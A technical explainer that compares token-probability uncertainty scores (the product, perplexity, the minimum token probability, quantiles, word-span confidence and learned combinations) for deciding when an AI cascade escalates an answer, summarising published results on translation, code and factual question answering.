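Suppose $u$ is the negative logarithm of the product, and the line that predicts it from length is $\hat{u} = 0.05|y| + 1$. A 20-token translation with $u = 3$ is 1 above its predicted value of 2. A 100-token translation with $u = 5$ is 1 below its predicted value of 6. The raw product would escalate the long translation first, but the corrected score would escalate the short one first. Fitting the line requires only scores and lengths, so the translations don't have to be labeled.

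In mathematics and summarisation, removing the whole trend would also remove the part that differences in quality justify. For these tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, which predicts quality from length:

$$\hat{q}(y) = \delta |y| + \gamma.$$

They treat low quality as the true uncertainty, so they add back $-\hat{q}$:

$$u^{\text{corr}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y) - \hat{q}(y).$$

The first subtraction flattens the score, and the second gives it the slope $-\delta$. In the normalised units of the table, the quality slope for Llama on mathematics was −0.277, so a corrected score should rise with length at a rate of 0.277. This makes the product's slope gentler than before and reverses the direction of perplexity's slope. The second subtraction needs quality labels for past outputs. It also needs the two lines to be on comparable scales, or the choice of units would determine how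 much of the trend returns.

### How much the correction helped

To compare scores, Vashurin and colleagues discarded the most uncertain outputs step by step and tracked the average quality of the rest. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. This is close to what a cascade needs, since it also removes the most doubtful answers first. The average gains from the correction were:

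| Score | Translation (COMET metric) | News summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The results in the mathematics column are consistent with the slopes. Correcting the product for length changed little because it already gave long solutions lower scores, whereas the two averages had given them higher scores.

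The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. With Llama on Finnish–English translation, the correction raised the product's ratio from 0.19 to 0.47, while perplexity's stayed at 0.52. On one Russian–English set, the product's ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.41 and perplexity's rose from 0.32 to 0.46.

These tables also compare the product directly with the geometric mean, because perplexity ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean. By the COMET metric, the uncorrected geometric mean did better in 14 of the 24 translation cases, the product did better in 9, and they tied in one. After correction, the geometric mean did better in 18 and the product in 6. So a good part of the product's competitiveness in translation came from the geometric mean's own length bias. Corrected mean token entropy was best or tied for best in 22 of the 24 cases, but it requires the model's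 full distribution at each step, which many commercial interfaces don't return.

A fitted line is specific to its task and model, so a cascade that handles both translations and summaries would need a separate line for each, and a new model would need new lines. The corrected score also isn't a probability and can be negative, so its threshold has to be chosen using past answers.

### Applying the correction to the minimum

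Vashurin and colleagues tested six measures of uncertainty: the product, perplexity, mean token entropy and three that rely on sampling several outputs. They didn't test the minimum, but the method could be applied to it by setting $u(y) = -\ln m(y)$, where $m(y)$ is the smallest token probability in the answer, then fitting the trend on past answers and subtracting it as before.

A straight line is probably the wrong shape. Unlike the product, the minimum falls only when a token is less probable than all the earlier ones, and this happens less and less often as the answer goes on. A simple model shows what to expect. If the negative log-probabilities were independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, the expected value of the largest of $n$ draws would be

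$$\mu\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n}\right) \approx \mu(\ln n + 0.58).$$

Going from 10 to 20 tokens would then raise the expected uncertainty by about as much as going from 100 to 200. This suggests fitting the line to the logarithm of the length:

$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha \ln |y| + \beta.$$

Real token probabilities aren't independent, and later tokens are easier, so the true curve may flatten sooner.

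Vashurin and colleagues also tried curves for Llama's translations, and the shape affected the results. By the COMET metric, a cubic did better than a straight line for the product on six of eight datasets, but a quadratic did worse than a straight line for perplexity on seven of eight. Anyone correcting the minimum should therefore compare several shapes, along with the uncorrected minimum, on answers not used in the fit.

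## What the minimum measures and where it fails

The minimum score is the smallest token probability in an answer:

$$m(y) = \min_{1 \le i \le n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The minimum avoids the main faults of the product and the average. A low-probability token affects the score as much in a long answer as in a short one, and an extra token at 0.99 doesn't change the score if the answer already contains a less probable one. But the score depends on a single token, which may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

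### How the minimum relates to the other scores

For any answer, the product is at most the minimum, and the minimum is at most the geometric mean. To prove this, write $P$ for the product of the $n$ token probabilities and $m$ for the smallest of them. One of the factors in $P$ is $m$ and the others are at most 1, so $P \le m$. Every factor is also at least $m$, so $P \ge m^n$, and taking the $n$-th root gives $P^{1/n} \ge m$. Together,

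$$P \le m \le P^{1/n}.$$

The minimum equals the geometric mean only when all tokens have the same probability, as in answer B from the first section. It equals the product only when every token but one has probability 1, or when the answer is a single token.

With one shared threshold, the product escalates every answer that the minimum does, and the minimum escalates every answer that the geometric mean does. This nesting is no longer guaranteed if each score has its own tuned threshold.

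The gap between the product and the minimum has a simple form. If $R$ is the product of all the other token probabilities, then $P = m \times R$. For the three invented answers:

| Answer | Minimum | All other tokens multiplied | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.770 | 0.654 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.553 | 0.166 |

In answer C, the low-probability token contributes a factor of 0.30 to the product, and the 59 high-probability tokens together contribute 0.553. In answer B, almost all of the product's decline comes from tokens that the minimum leaves out. Choosing between the two scores means deciding whether those small uncertainties, taken together, help predict that an answer is wrong.

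Suppose a model copies a 60-token serial number from a poor scan, and each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The whole number is right with probability 0.99^60, or about 0.55. The product equals this probability, while the minimum, 0.99, is far too high. If the same small uncertainties were instead about wording, such as whether to write "also" or "too", they wouldn't affect whether the answer is correct, and the product would be far too low. Most answers contain both kinds of uncertainty.

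Gupta and colleagues warn that a sum or average of log-probabilities can mask individual uncertain tokens, and describe the sum as too optimistic in such cases. The sum can't be too optimistic as an absolute value, since the product never exceeds the minimum, but the masking does affect how answers are ranked. Answer C's least probable token is much less probable than answer B's, yet B has the lower product, because its 119 slightly uncertain tokens lower the product more than C's one very uncertain token does.

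### The weakest-link argument

The best-known argument for the minimum comes from semantic parsing, the task of translating a request in ordinary language into a program. *Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) examined how well the confidence of such systems matched their accuracy, and states that "a prediction is only as good as its weakest link." One of its datasets, SMCalFlow, pairs requests to a digital assistant, such as "Do I have anything going on tonight?", with programs that carry them out. A single wrong function name can make the assistant do the wrong thing, even if the model gave the parentheses a very high probability.

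Dilution is also severe in programs because syntax makes many tokens nearly certain. For example, most queries in SQL, the standard database language, begin with SELECT.

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme compared the minimum with the mean as the confidence score for whole SMCalFlow programs. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Minimum | Mean |
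|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 6.23 | 16.85 |
| T5-large | 8.29 | 18.01 |
| MISO | 5.57 | 5.49 |

BART-large and T5-large write the program out as text, while MISO predicts the nodes and edges of a graph. MISO's output therefore has fewer predictable punctuation tokens to raise the mean, which may be why the choice of score made no difference for it.

These results support the minimum over the mean, but the study didn't compare the minimum with the product. The results also concern calibration, not ranking. BART-large and T5-large were badly overconfident when scored by the mean, and the minimum is never above the mean, so switching to the minimum was likely to improve calibration.

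The argument also fits programs better than prose. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme chose programs partly because few different outputs mean the same thing, so a weak token there is more likely to reflect doubt about the meaning. Their models had trained on more than 100,000 SMCalFlow examples and were seldom unsure. Across the three models, three quarters of the programs had a minimum of at least 0.86. A threshold that suits such a model would escalate nearly every paragraph from a general chat model. (The same two researchers later used confidence scores to decide when a system should check its interpretation with the user, which the section on thresholds takes up.)

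### Why a false passage often has one weak token

In prose, the case for the minimum depends on how uncertainty is spread across a false statement. In the earlier "Harry Potter" example, probabilities were near zero at the start of a wrong title and near one in the rest. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) tested whether this pattern is general.

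They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators had marked each unsupported or contradictory passage. They recomputed the token-level outputs for responses from four open models, three Llama 2 models and one from Mistral. They then grouped the false tokens by position within the marked passage and measured how well various uncertainty signals separated each group from the true tokens.

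The best signals had an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token of a false passage in all four models, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. The median false passage was six to eight tokens long, so an average over a typical false passage would combine one informative token with five or more uninformative ones, while the minimum keeps the informative one.

*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) gives earlier evidence for the same conclusion, from running FLAN-T5 XL over summaries with marked false passages. The average token probability was 0.2 at the start of a false passage and 0.5 to 0.6 for other tokens, though the values varied widely.

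An AUROC of 0.8 for single tokens is less impressive for scoring a whole answer, because a randomly chosen true token looks more uncertain than the first false one 20% of the time. In an answer with one false passage and 99 true tokens, on average about 20 of the true tokens would look more uncertain than the start of the false passage, so the minimum would often come from a true token. Snel and Oh also found that the strength of the first-token signal varied widely between responses. Their clearest signal was entropy, which a minimum over token probabilities doesn't use.

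### Earlier uses of the minimum

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tested $\max(-\log p)$, the negative logarithm of the smallest token probability in a sentence, which ranks sentences the same way as the minimum. GPT-3 wrote 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found some inaccuracy in about 73% of the 1,908 sentences.

The table compares the minimum with the average log-probability by area under the precision–recall curve. Random scores get an area equal to the percentage of sentences in the target class.

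| Target sentences | Random | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any inaccuracy | 73.0 | 83.2 | 87.5 |
| Entirely false, in passages that are not entirely false | 29.7 | 38.9 | 35.9 |
| Accurate | 27.0 | 54.0 | 50.5 |

The minimum was better at finding sentences with any inaccuracy, and the average was better at the other two tasks. One possible reason is that a sentence with a single wrong date may contain just one low-probability token, whereas an entirely false sentence may contain several, which lower the average further.

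The experiment also showed that the minimum can fail when the probabilities come from a model other than the one that wrote the text. Manakul and colleagues had LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, assign probabilities to GPT-3's text. They scored each passage by averaging the minimum-based scores of its sentences. With GPT-3's own probabilities, these scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human judgements of inaccuracy. With LLaMA's, the correlation was −0.23, so passages that scored as more doubtful tended to be more accurate. The correlation for the average log-probability also fell but stayed positive, at 0.22. They argue that even a common token can be improbable under a model that would have phrased the sentence differently, and one such token is enough to set the minimum.

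Manakul and colleagues tested a variation on the minimum that did not use token probabilities. They sampled further responses from GPT-3, counted how often each token occurred in them, and scored a sentence by its rarest token. The correlation with human judgements rose to 0.65, but each question required 20 extra responses.

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the minimum to decide when to look up documents while a model writes a long answer. In its system, FLARE, the model drafts the next sentence and keeps the draft if every token has a probability of at least $\theta$. Otherwise, FLARE uses the draft to search for documents, and the model rewrites the sentence with them in view. This is the same escalation rule with the minimum as the score, but it is applied to each sentence and triggers a search instead of a call to a stronger model.

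FLARE also uses low-probability tokens to decide what to look up. If the draft says that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, and the university's name has a low probability, FLARE can leave the name out of the search query or search for which university he attended. On a set of questions that require combining two facts, leaving out tokens with probabilities below 0.4 raised the share of exactly correct answers from 48.8% to 51.0%. A cascade that escalates to a person could similarly use the minimum to highlight the token that caused the escalation, which the product can't identify.

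Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the minimum with other triggers, but they varied the threshold. Triggering a search for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common sense, accuracy fell when the share rose above 50%. They attribute the drop to noise from unnecessary searches.

These rates are acceptable for a cheap search run on one sentence at a time. If each sentence independently had a 60% chance of containing a token below the threshold, a five-sentence answer would have a 99% chance of containing at least one. A cascade with that threshold would send nearly every five-sentence answer to the expensive model.

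### The minimum also depends on length

The same arithmetic applies to tokens. Suppose each token of a right answer has a chance $q$ of falling below the threshold $t$, independently of the others. The system keeps the answer only if none of its $n$ tokens does, which has probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 0.5%, the acceptance rate for right answers is:

| Tokens | Right answers kept |
|---|---|
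| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 500 | 8% |

So a threshold that works well for one-sentence answers could escalate more than nine in ten correct page-length answers. This agrees with the FLAN-T5 results, where using the minimum also biased escalation toward long translations.

The exponential decline here resembles the product's but has a different cause. If each of an answer's 500 tokens has probability 0.99, the product is 0.0066, but the minimum is 0.99, the same as for a single token. Adding tokens lowers the minimum only when one of them has a lower probability than all the earlier tokens.

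This makes the minimum's length problem much easier to correct by changing the threshold. Suppose, as in the last section's simple model, that negative log-probabilities are independent draws from an exponential distribution, here with mean 0.15. The chance $q$ that a token's probability falls below $t$ is then $t^{1/0.15}$. A threshold of 0.45 makes $q$ about 0.5%, so the system keeps 61% of right 100-token answers. To keep the same share of right 500-token answers, $q$ must fall to 0.1%, which requires a threshold of about 0.35. Over the same change in length, the product of a typical answer falls from about $10^{-7}$ to about $10^{-33}$. However, lowering the minimum's threshold also lets more wrong answers pass.

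The formula probably exaggerates how quickly acceptance falls with length, because weak tokens tend to cluster in answers to difficult questions. If half of the right answers have no chance of a weak token and the other half have a 1% chance at each position, the average is still 0.5%. But the system keeps 68% of right answers at 100 tokens and 50% at 500, because the easy half always passes. The actual rate of decline therefore has to be measured from past answers.

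### Right answers with a low minimum

A choice between equally good wordings lowers the minimum as much as a choice between facts. If five openings are equally likely, the first token has a probability of 0.2, whichever the model picks. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme note that in a program, the conditions `x > 0 AND x < 5` mean the same in either order, so a model might be unsure which to write first even when it is certain of the meaning.

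The minimum handles many small wording choices better than the product. In the earlier example with ten two-way choices of phrasing, the product is about 0.001 and the minimum is 0.5. The minimum does worse with a single choice among many options, which is common at the start of a sentence.

In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place name, and marked 15% as false. Among the first six words of a sentence, 9% were false, compared with 36% of the last six. Yet token probabilities tended to be low at the start of sentences and too high later. In one biography, the opening "Fernandinho began" looked more uncertain than the later "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". The smallest probability in a sentence may therefore often come from its opening, where errors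 are rarest.

Rare names cause similar false alarms. A model may give the first token of a correct name a low probability because many other names could have appeared there. Yeh and colleagues found that scores based on token probability and entropy often gave high uncertainty to correct names, including the film title "A Bronx Tale". With probabilities from Llama 3 8B, they scored each unit by its average negative log-probability and chose the threshold that best balanced missed errors against false alarms. This method flagged 74% of the false units, but only 18% of the flagged units were false, hardly more than the 15% expected from flagging at random.

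The problem is probably less severe in a cascade, which normally has the probabilities from the model that wrote the answer. Yeh and colleagues measured the probabilities with 17 open models, none of which had written the biographies, and the GPT-3 experiment showed how much using another model's probabilities can weaken a score.

Unfamiliar material can also make correct output look doubtful. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, applied the weakest-link idea to database queries, using the highest entropy at any position as the uncertainty score. When T5-large faced databases it hadn't seen in training, the system detected 80% of the wrong queries but also rejected many correct ones. The share of questions that received a correct query fell from 63% to 42%. On medical records, where many of the errors came from questions the database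 couldn't answer, the share fell only from 69% to 65%. (A later section compares the minimum with the product on database queries.)

The minimum also depends on how the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, splits a word. By the chain rule, a word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If a surname with a probability of 0.36 is a single token, the minimum is at most 0.36. If it is split into two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 each, the minimum can be as high as 0.6, although the name is no more probable. The product is the same in both cases. A threshold for the minimum may therefore stop working when the first model is replaced by one with a different tokenizer. This is one reason to score whole words or longer spans, as *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) does.

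### Wrong answers with a high minimum

The minimum does not depend on how many weak tokens an answer contains. Suppose answer C has one token at 0.30, and another 60-token answer has twenty tokens at 0.31 and forty at 0.99. Answer C ranks as slightly more doubtful by the minimum, but the second answer's product is nearly four billion times smaller, and its geometric mean is 0.67, compared with 0.97 for answer C. If the weak tokens in the second answer are dates and names, that answer is much more likely to contain an error, but a cascade using the minimum would still escalate answer C first.

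The minimum doesn't account for how many claims in an answer are doubtful. This matters most for long factual answers, where that number strongly affects the chance that at least one claim is false. An answer with twenty independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, has only a 12% chance of being entirely correct, compared with 90% for an answer with one such claim. If each claim's probability is reflected in one token, both answers have a minimum of 0.90.

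The minimum also fails when a wrong answer contains no low-probability token. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers that models gave despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Many correct answers came with low certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found that a significant share of such errors remained even at high levels of certainty.

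If every token in a short wrong answer has a probability near 1, the minimum, the product and the geometric mean are all near 1, so switching to another summary of the same probabilities wouldn't catch the error. Catching it requires other evidence, such as a second model's answer or a search.

### Results on computer code

Code is a good test of the weakest-link argument because one wrong token can break a program, and running the program shows whether it works. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested the minimum on 1,711 programming problems: 1,055 in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL. Five models from OpenAI and Google wrote the solutions. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed all the tests, and an SQL query counted as correct if its output matched the reference solution's output.

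They compared the minimum with the geometric mean and several other scores. They also tested minimum negentropy, which finds the position where the model's probability is most evenly spread over its top few candidates and rescales the result so that 1 means certainty. These are the AUROCs averaged over the five models:

| Language | Geometric mean | Minimum | Minimum negentropy |
|---|---|---|---|
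| Python | 0.704 | 0.752 | 0.776 |
| Java | 0.597 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| SQL | 0.613 | 0.644 | 0.676 |

The minimum had a higher AUROC than the geometric mean in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language, including all five for Java. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, from 0.580 to 0.762. The geometric mean did better for both of OpenAI's models on Python, and for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on SQL. The SQL set is small, so differences of a few hundredths there could be due to chance.

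These results support using the weakest position rather than the average, but the comparison didn't include the raw product. Minimum negentropy did better still and was the best single-response score in 12 of the 15 combinations. It requires the probabilities of several candidate tokens at each step, which some interfaces return. Methods that sampled ten more programs and asked a language model which ones were equivalent usually did best, reaching 0.87 on Python, but they require far more computation than reading off one number.

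The calibration results depended on the language. The table shows the average gap between score and accuracy, again averaged over the five models:

| Language | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Java | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| SQL | 0.57 | 0.21 |

On Python, the minimum was far too low as an estimate of correctness. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the problems, yet the gap for its minimum was 0.82, so even programs that passed every test must usually have contained a very improbable token. On SQL, the models were right only 21% to 45% of the time, so a score that is low for almost every answer will be close to the success rate. The minimum was therefore better calibrated on SQL in large part because the problems were hard. A threshold of 0.5 on the minimum would have escalated most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct Python programs, even though the minimum ranked them well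 above the incorrect ones.

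## Quantiles, word spans and learned combinations

The minimum uses only one token probability. The product and the averages use all of them, but give a comma the same weight as a surname. Several scores lie between these extremes. Some use a less extreme token probability or group tokens into words, and others weight tokens by importance or use a trained model to combine several scores.

### Quantile scores

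The quantile score at fraction $\alpha$ is the value below which that fraction of an answer's token probabilities fall. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the minimum, 0.5 the median, and 1 the largest token probability. If the position falls between two tokens in sorted order, software usually interpolates between their probabilities.

For the three invented answers from the first section, the 10% quantile is about 0.87 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.99 for C. Answer C's one token at 0.30 has no effect because the lowest tenth of its 60 tokens is six tokens, and the other five are all at 0.99.

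The advantage of a quantile is that it settles down as answers get longer. In the last section's simple model, the chance that a token's probability falls below $t$ is $t^{1/0.15}$. Setting this to 0.1 gives a 10% quantile of about 0.71 at any length, apart from sampling noise, while the minimum keeps falling:

| Tokens | Median of the minimum | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | about 0.71 |
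| 200 | 0.43 | about 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | about 0.71 |

The 10% quantile can miss a single error because about 20 tokens in a 200-token answer lie below it. If one of them is a false date with a probability of 0.01, the score hardly changes. A smaller fraction has the same problem in longer answers. The 1% quantile has about two tokens below it in a 200-token answer and ten in a 1,000-token answer. With any fixed fraction above zero, more low-probability tokens fall below the quantile as the answer gets longer, and how low their probabilities are has little effect on the score.

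Quantiles work better than the minimum when many tokens have low probabilities. The last section compared answer C with a 60-token answer that had twenty tokens at 0.31, and the minimum ranked C as slightly more doubtful. The 10% quantile is 0.99 for C and 0.31 for the other answer, so it ranks the other answer as more doubtful, which is more sensible if those twenty tokens are names and dates.

Real token probabilities also tend to rise over the course of an answer, so a quantile can have a length bias of its own.

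### What low and high quantiles pick out

Gupta and colleagues proposed quantiles for cascades and looked at which French-to-English translations each quantile would escalate first. With the minimum, the first translations escalated were those with repetitions or unknown symbols. One had question marks in place of the "ï" in "Loïc", and another said three times that a concert recording had joined the repertoire.

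The 80% quantile picked out short outputs, such as "Obama lays out his reform plan". A low value means that at least four fifths of the tokens are uncertain. A six-word headline can meet this condition much more easily than a long translation, because most of a long translation's tokens come late and are easy to predict.

The two quantiles detect different faults, so neither can replace the other. Both worked well as escalation scores on this dataset, while the 40% quantile did no better than the average. No single quantile was best on every dataset.

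### Learning the combination

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a small network to combine the quantiles. Its input is 22 numbers per answer: 20 quantiles, the total log-probability and the average log-probability. The quantile levels are 0.01 apart up to 0.1 and 0.1 apart after that.

Quantiles suit this purpose because they turn an answer of any length into a list of fixed length. Giving the network the token probabilities in order, with short answers padded with zeros, did worse in many cases, probably because the tenth token of one answer doesn't correspond to the tenth token of another. Sorting the probabilities before padding them also did worse than using quantiles.

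The training target is more important than the network. For tasks with right and wrong answers, each training question gets a label $z$, which is 1 only if the large model is right and the small one is wrong:

| Small model | Large model | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

This differs from ordinary error detection in the second row, because the network can learn not to escalate questions that neither model can answer. The label treats the last two rows alike, although escalation is merely wasteful in one row but harmful in the other.

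If $g$ is the network's output and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, training minimises the logistic loss

$$-z\ln\sigma(g) - (1-z)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(g)\bigr).$$

A high $g$ means that escalation is likely to help, so $-g$ serves as the confidence score. For translation, the target is the difference between the two models' BLEURT scores, and the loss is the squared error. The target is negative when the small model did better.

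The network has five layers with 32 hidden units each and trains on at most 10,000 examples per dataset. Running it takes almost no compute. Most of the effort goes into the labels, because both models have to answer every training question and someone or something has to mark both sets of answers. After training, the cascade needs only the small model's token probabilities to decide whether to escalate. The learned rule was the most consistent method across the datasets, but it was specific to one pair of FLAN-T5 models and one task at a time.

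Gupta and colleagues also fed embeddings to the network. These are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally. One version used the small model's embeddings averaged over the answer. Another added the large model's first-layer embedding of the first token, which helped most in classification, where an answer is only a token or two long. But this second version requires access to the large model's internals and some computation in the large model for every question, even those the system doesn't escalate.

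Bouchard used a much simpler learned rule, logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability. The inputs were five scores: the minimum, the geometric mean, a probability margin, and the mean and minimum of negentropy, the rescaled entropy measure from the code experiments. The model was trained to predict whether the first model's answer was correct. These labels are easier to collect because they don't require the second model's answers, but they don't show which errors the second model could fix.

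Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, trained classifiers on four inputs computed from the probabilities that a second model assigned to tokens at each position in the text. The first two were the minimum and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities of the tokens actually written. The third was the largest gap in probability between the second model's most probable token and the one written, and the fourth was the smallest gap between its most and least probable tokens at any position.

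They trained on 10% of the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each right answer with a false one, and tested on the rest. Accuracy was 95% with BART as the second model. ChatGPT had reached 63% when asked directly whether an answer was false.

That result looks too good. In another column of the same table, accuracy was 96% when BART didn't see the question at all. For summaries, it was 77% with the source document and 99% without it. A classifier can't check a summary against a document that neither it nor BART has seen, so it had probably learned how the benchmark's false texts were worded. Learned rules always carry this risk, so a cascade's own past answers are safer training data than a benchmark with specially written errors.

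### The least confident pair of words

*Lowest Span Confidence* keeps the weakest-link idea but applies it to words, and it needs no training. The steps are:

1. Join the tokens back into words, where a word is any stretch of text between spaces. Attached punctuation belongs to the word.
2. Average the token probabilities within each word, using the arithmetic mean. Call the result $q_k$ for word $k$.
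3. Average each word with the next one.
4. Take the lowest of these pair averages.

In symbols, for an answer of $M$ words,

$$C = \min_{1 \le k < M} \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}.$$

A one-word answer gets $q_1$. The published score is $-\ln C$, which measures risk and gives the same ranking in reverse.

Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, which was in March 1932, and the model writes "Officially the bridge opened in May 1931". With invented probabilities:

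| Word | Token probabilities | Word average | Average with next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officially | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| the | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| bridge | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| opened | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| in | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| May | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 1931 | 0.98, 0.30 | 0.64 | – |

The minimum is 0.20 and comes from "Officially", an unusual but harmless opening. The lowest pair average is 0.50 and comes from "May 1931", which contains the error. "Officially" no longer gives the lowest score because it is averaged with a high-probability neighbour.

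The same smoothing can hide a real error. If the model had given the month a probability of 0.96, the pair "May 1931" would score 0.80 and the lowest pair would again be "Officially the". Averaging dilutes the doubtful last two digits of the year twice, first with the predictable "19" and then with the month. If a wrong word's neighbour has a probability of 0.98, the pair can't score below 0.49, even if the wrong word's own probability is close to zero.

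The main tests used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 2,000 questions per dataset. These are the AUROCs on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from web searches, and SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage:

| Model | Dataset | Lowest pair | Minimum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.773 | 0.797 | 0.755 |
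| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.556 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 0.894 | 0.871 | 0.761 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.388 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SQuAD | 0.673 | 0.545 | 0.336 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SQuAD | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.627 |
| Mistral-7B | SQuAD | 0.804 | 0.753 | 0.642 |

The lowest pair beat the minimum in every SQuAD row, while each won twice on Natural Questions.

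Some of the SQuAD advantage may come from how answers were marked. An answer counted as correct if a text-comparison model rated it at least 0.9 similar to a reference answer, and SQuAD's references are short phrases. A correct answer in a full sentence could easily fail, so this marking, like marking by word overlap, favours confidence scores that fall as answers get longer. That would explain why perplexity did much worse than guessing for two models. Among correct answers, the lowest-pair score fell with length somewhat more than the minimum did.

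Results were similar on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. A language model judged the answers of one of the tested models, and the lowest pair had an AUROC of only 0.518, compared with 0.615 for the minimum.

### How wide the window should be

The same experiments varied the width of the window. The first column of results is an average over four models and four short-answer datasets. RAGTruth, described in the last section, is a collection of responses with false passages marked. FELM contains 847 longer answers in five subject areas that people checked for factual errors.

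| Score | Short answers | RAGTruth | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token | 0.752 | 0.428 | 0.490 |
| Lowest word | 0.807 | 0.375 | 0.565 |
| Lowest pair of words | 0.799 | 0.587 | 0.596 |
| Lowest run of five words | 0.748 | 0.616 | 0.615 |
| Lowest sentence average | 0.687 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Geometric mean of the whole answer | 0.621 | 0.473 | 0.573 |

On short answers, rebuilding words accounts for the whole improvement over the minimum, and pairing them adds nothing. On longer texts, single tokens and single words do badly because there are so many chances of an odd one, and wider windows help. The best width therefore depends on the length of the answers, and a cascade that handles both kinds might need two scores. (Windows over long chains of reasoning raise further questions, which a later section covers.)

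The choice of average also matters on long texts. Replacing the arithmetic mean of the two words' probabilities with the geometric mean changed little on short answers but lowered the RAGTruth AUROC from 0.587 to 0.383. The geometric mean approaches zero when either probability does, so a single improbable word can again make the whole score low.

Even 0.587 is weak, and length explains part of it. Among pairs of similar length from the same task and model, the false response was rated riskier than the clean one 52% of the time, barely above chance.

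Length also affects false alarms. With a threshold that caught 80% of wrong short answers, the lowest pair flagged 30% of the right answers in the shortest quarter and 71% in the longest, compared with 40% and 67% for the minimum. If a cascade uses one threshold for all outputs, the lowest pair is therefore better for short outputs and slightly worse for long ones.

A threshold chosen on one dataset carried over to others somewhat better with the lowest pair than with the minimum token probability. On the other datasets, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers was 69% for the pair and 64% for the minimum. The lowest single word did as well as the pair.

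The method worked well on one RAGTruth response, which said that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War when the sources said that India opposed American involvement. Perplexity ranked the response as fairly safe, but the pair "opposed Indian" put it among the riskiest 0.1%. The method failed on another response, which gave invented instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs in an oven. Even its lowest pair probability was high enough to rank the response among the safest 1%.

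If a cascade highlighted the weakest token for human review, as the last section suggested, a reviewer who looked only at the highlighted words would miss most of the errors. On RAGTruth responses with errors, the lowest-probability token fell inside a marked false passage only 1% of the time, and the lowest pair overlapped one 14% of the time.

The method also relies on spaces to separate words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai are normally written without them, so a whole sentence can count as one word. On a Japanese dataset, more than half of the responses counted as a single word. Using software that splits Japanese into words raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5 from 0.671 to 0.708, but similar software for Thai lowered it from 0.677 to 0.554.

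All the scoring models date from 2023 and 2024. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average AUROC on short answers stayed close to 0.75 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't seem to matter much. But newer models were trained differently and write longer answers, so these figures are a better guide to how the scores differ than to how well any of them would work in a cascade today.

### Weighting tokens by meaning

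A score based on word spans still treats "the bridge" and "May 1931" as equally important. Another score could give more weight to the tokens that answer the question.

Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, raise each token probability to its own power before multiplying:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})^{w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{2n} + \frac{u_i}{2}.$$

The importance values $u_i$ add up to 1. If they were all equal to $1/n$, the score would be the geometric mean.

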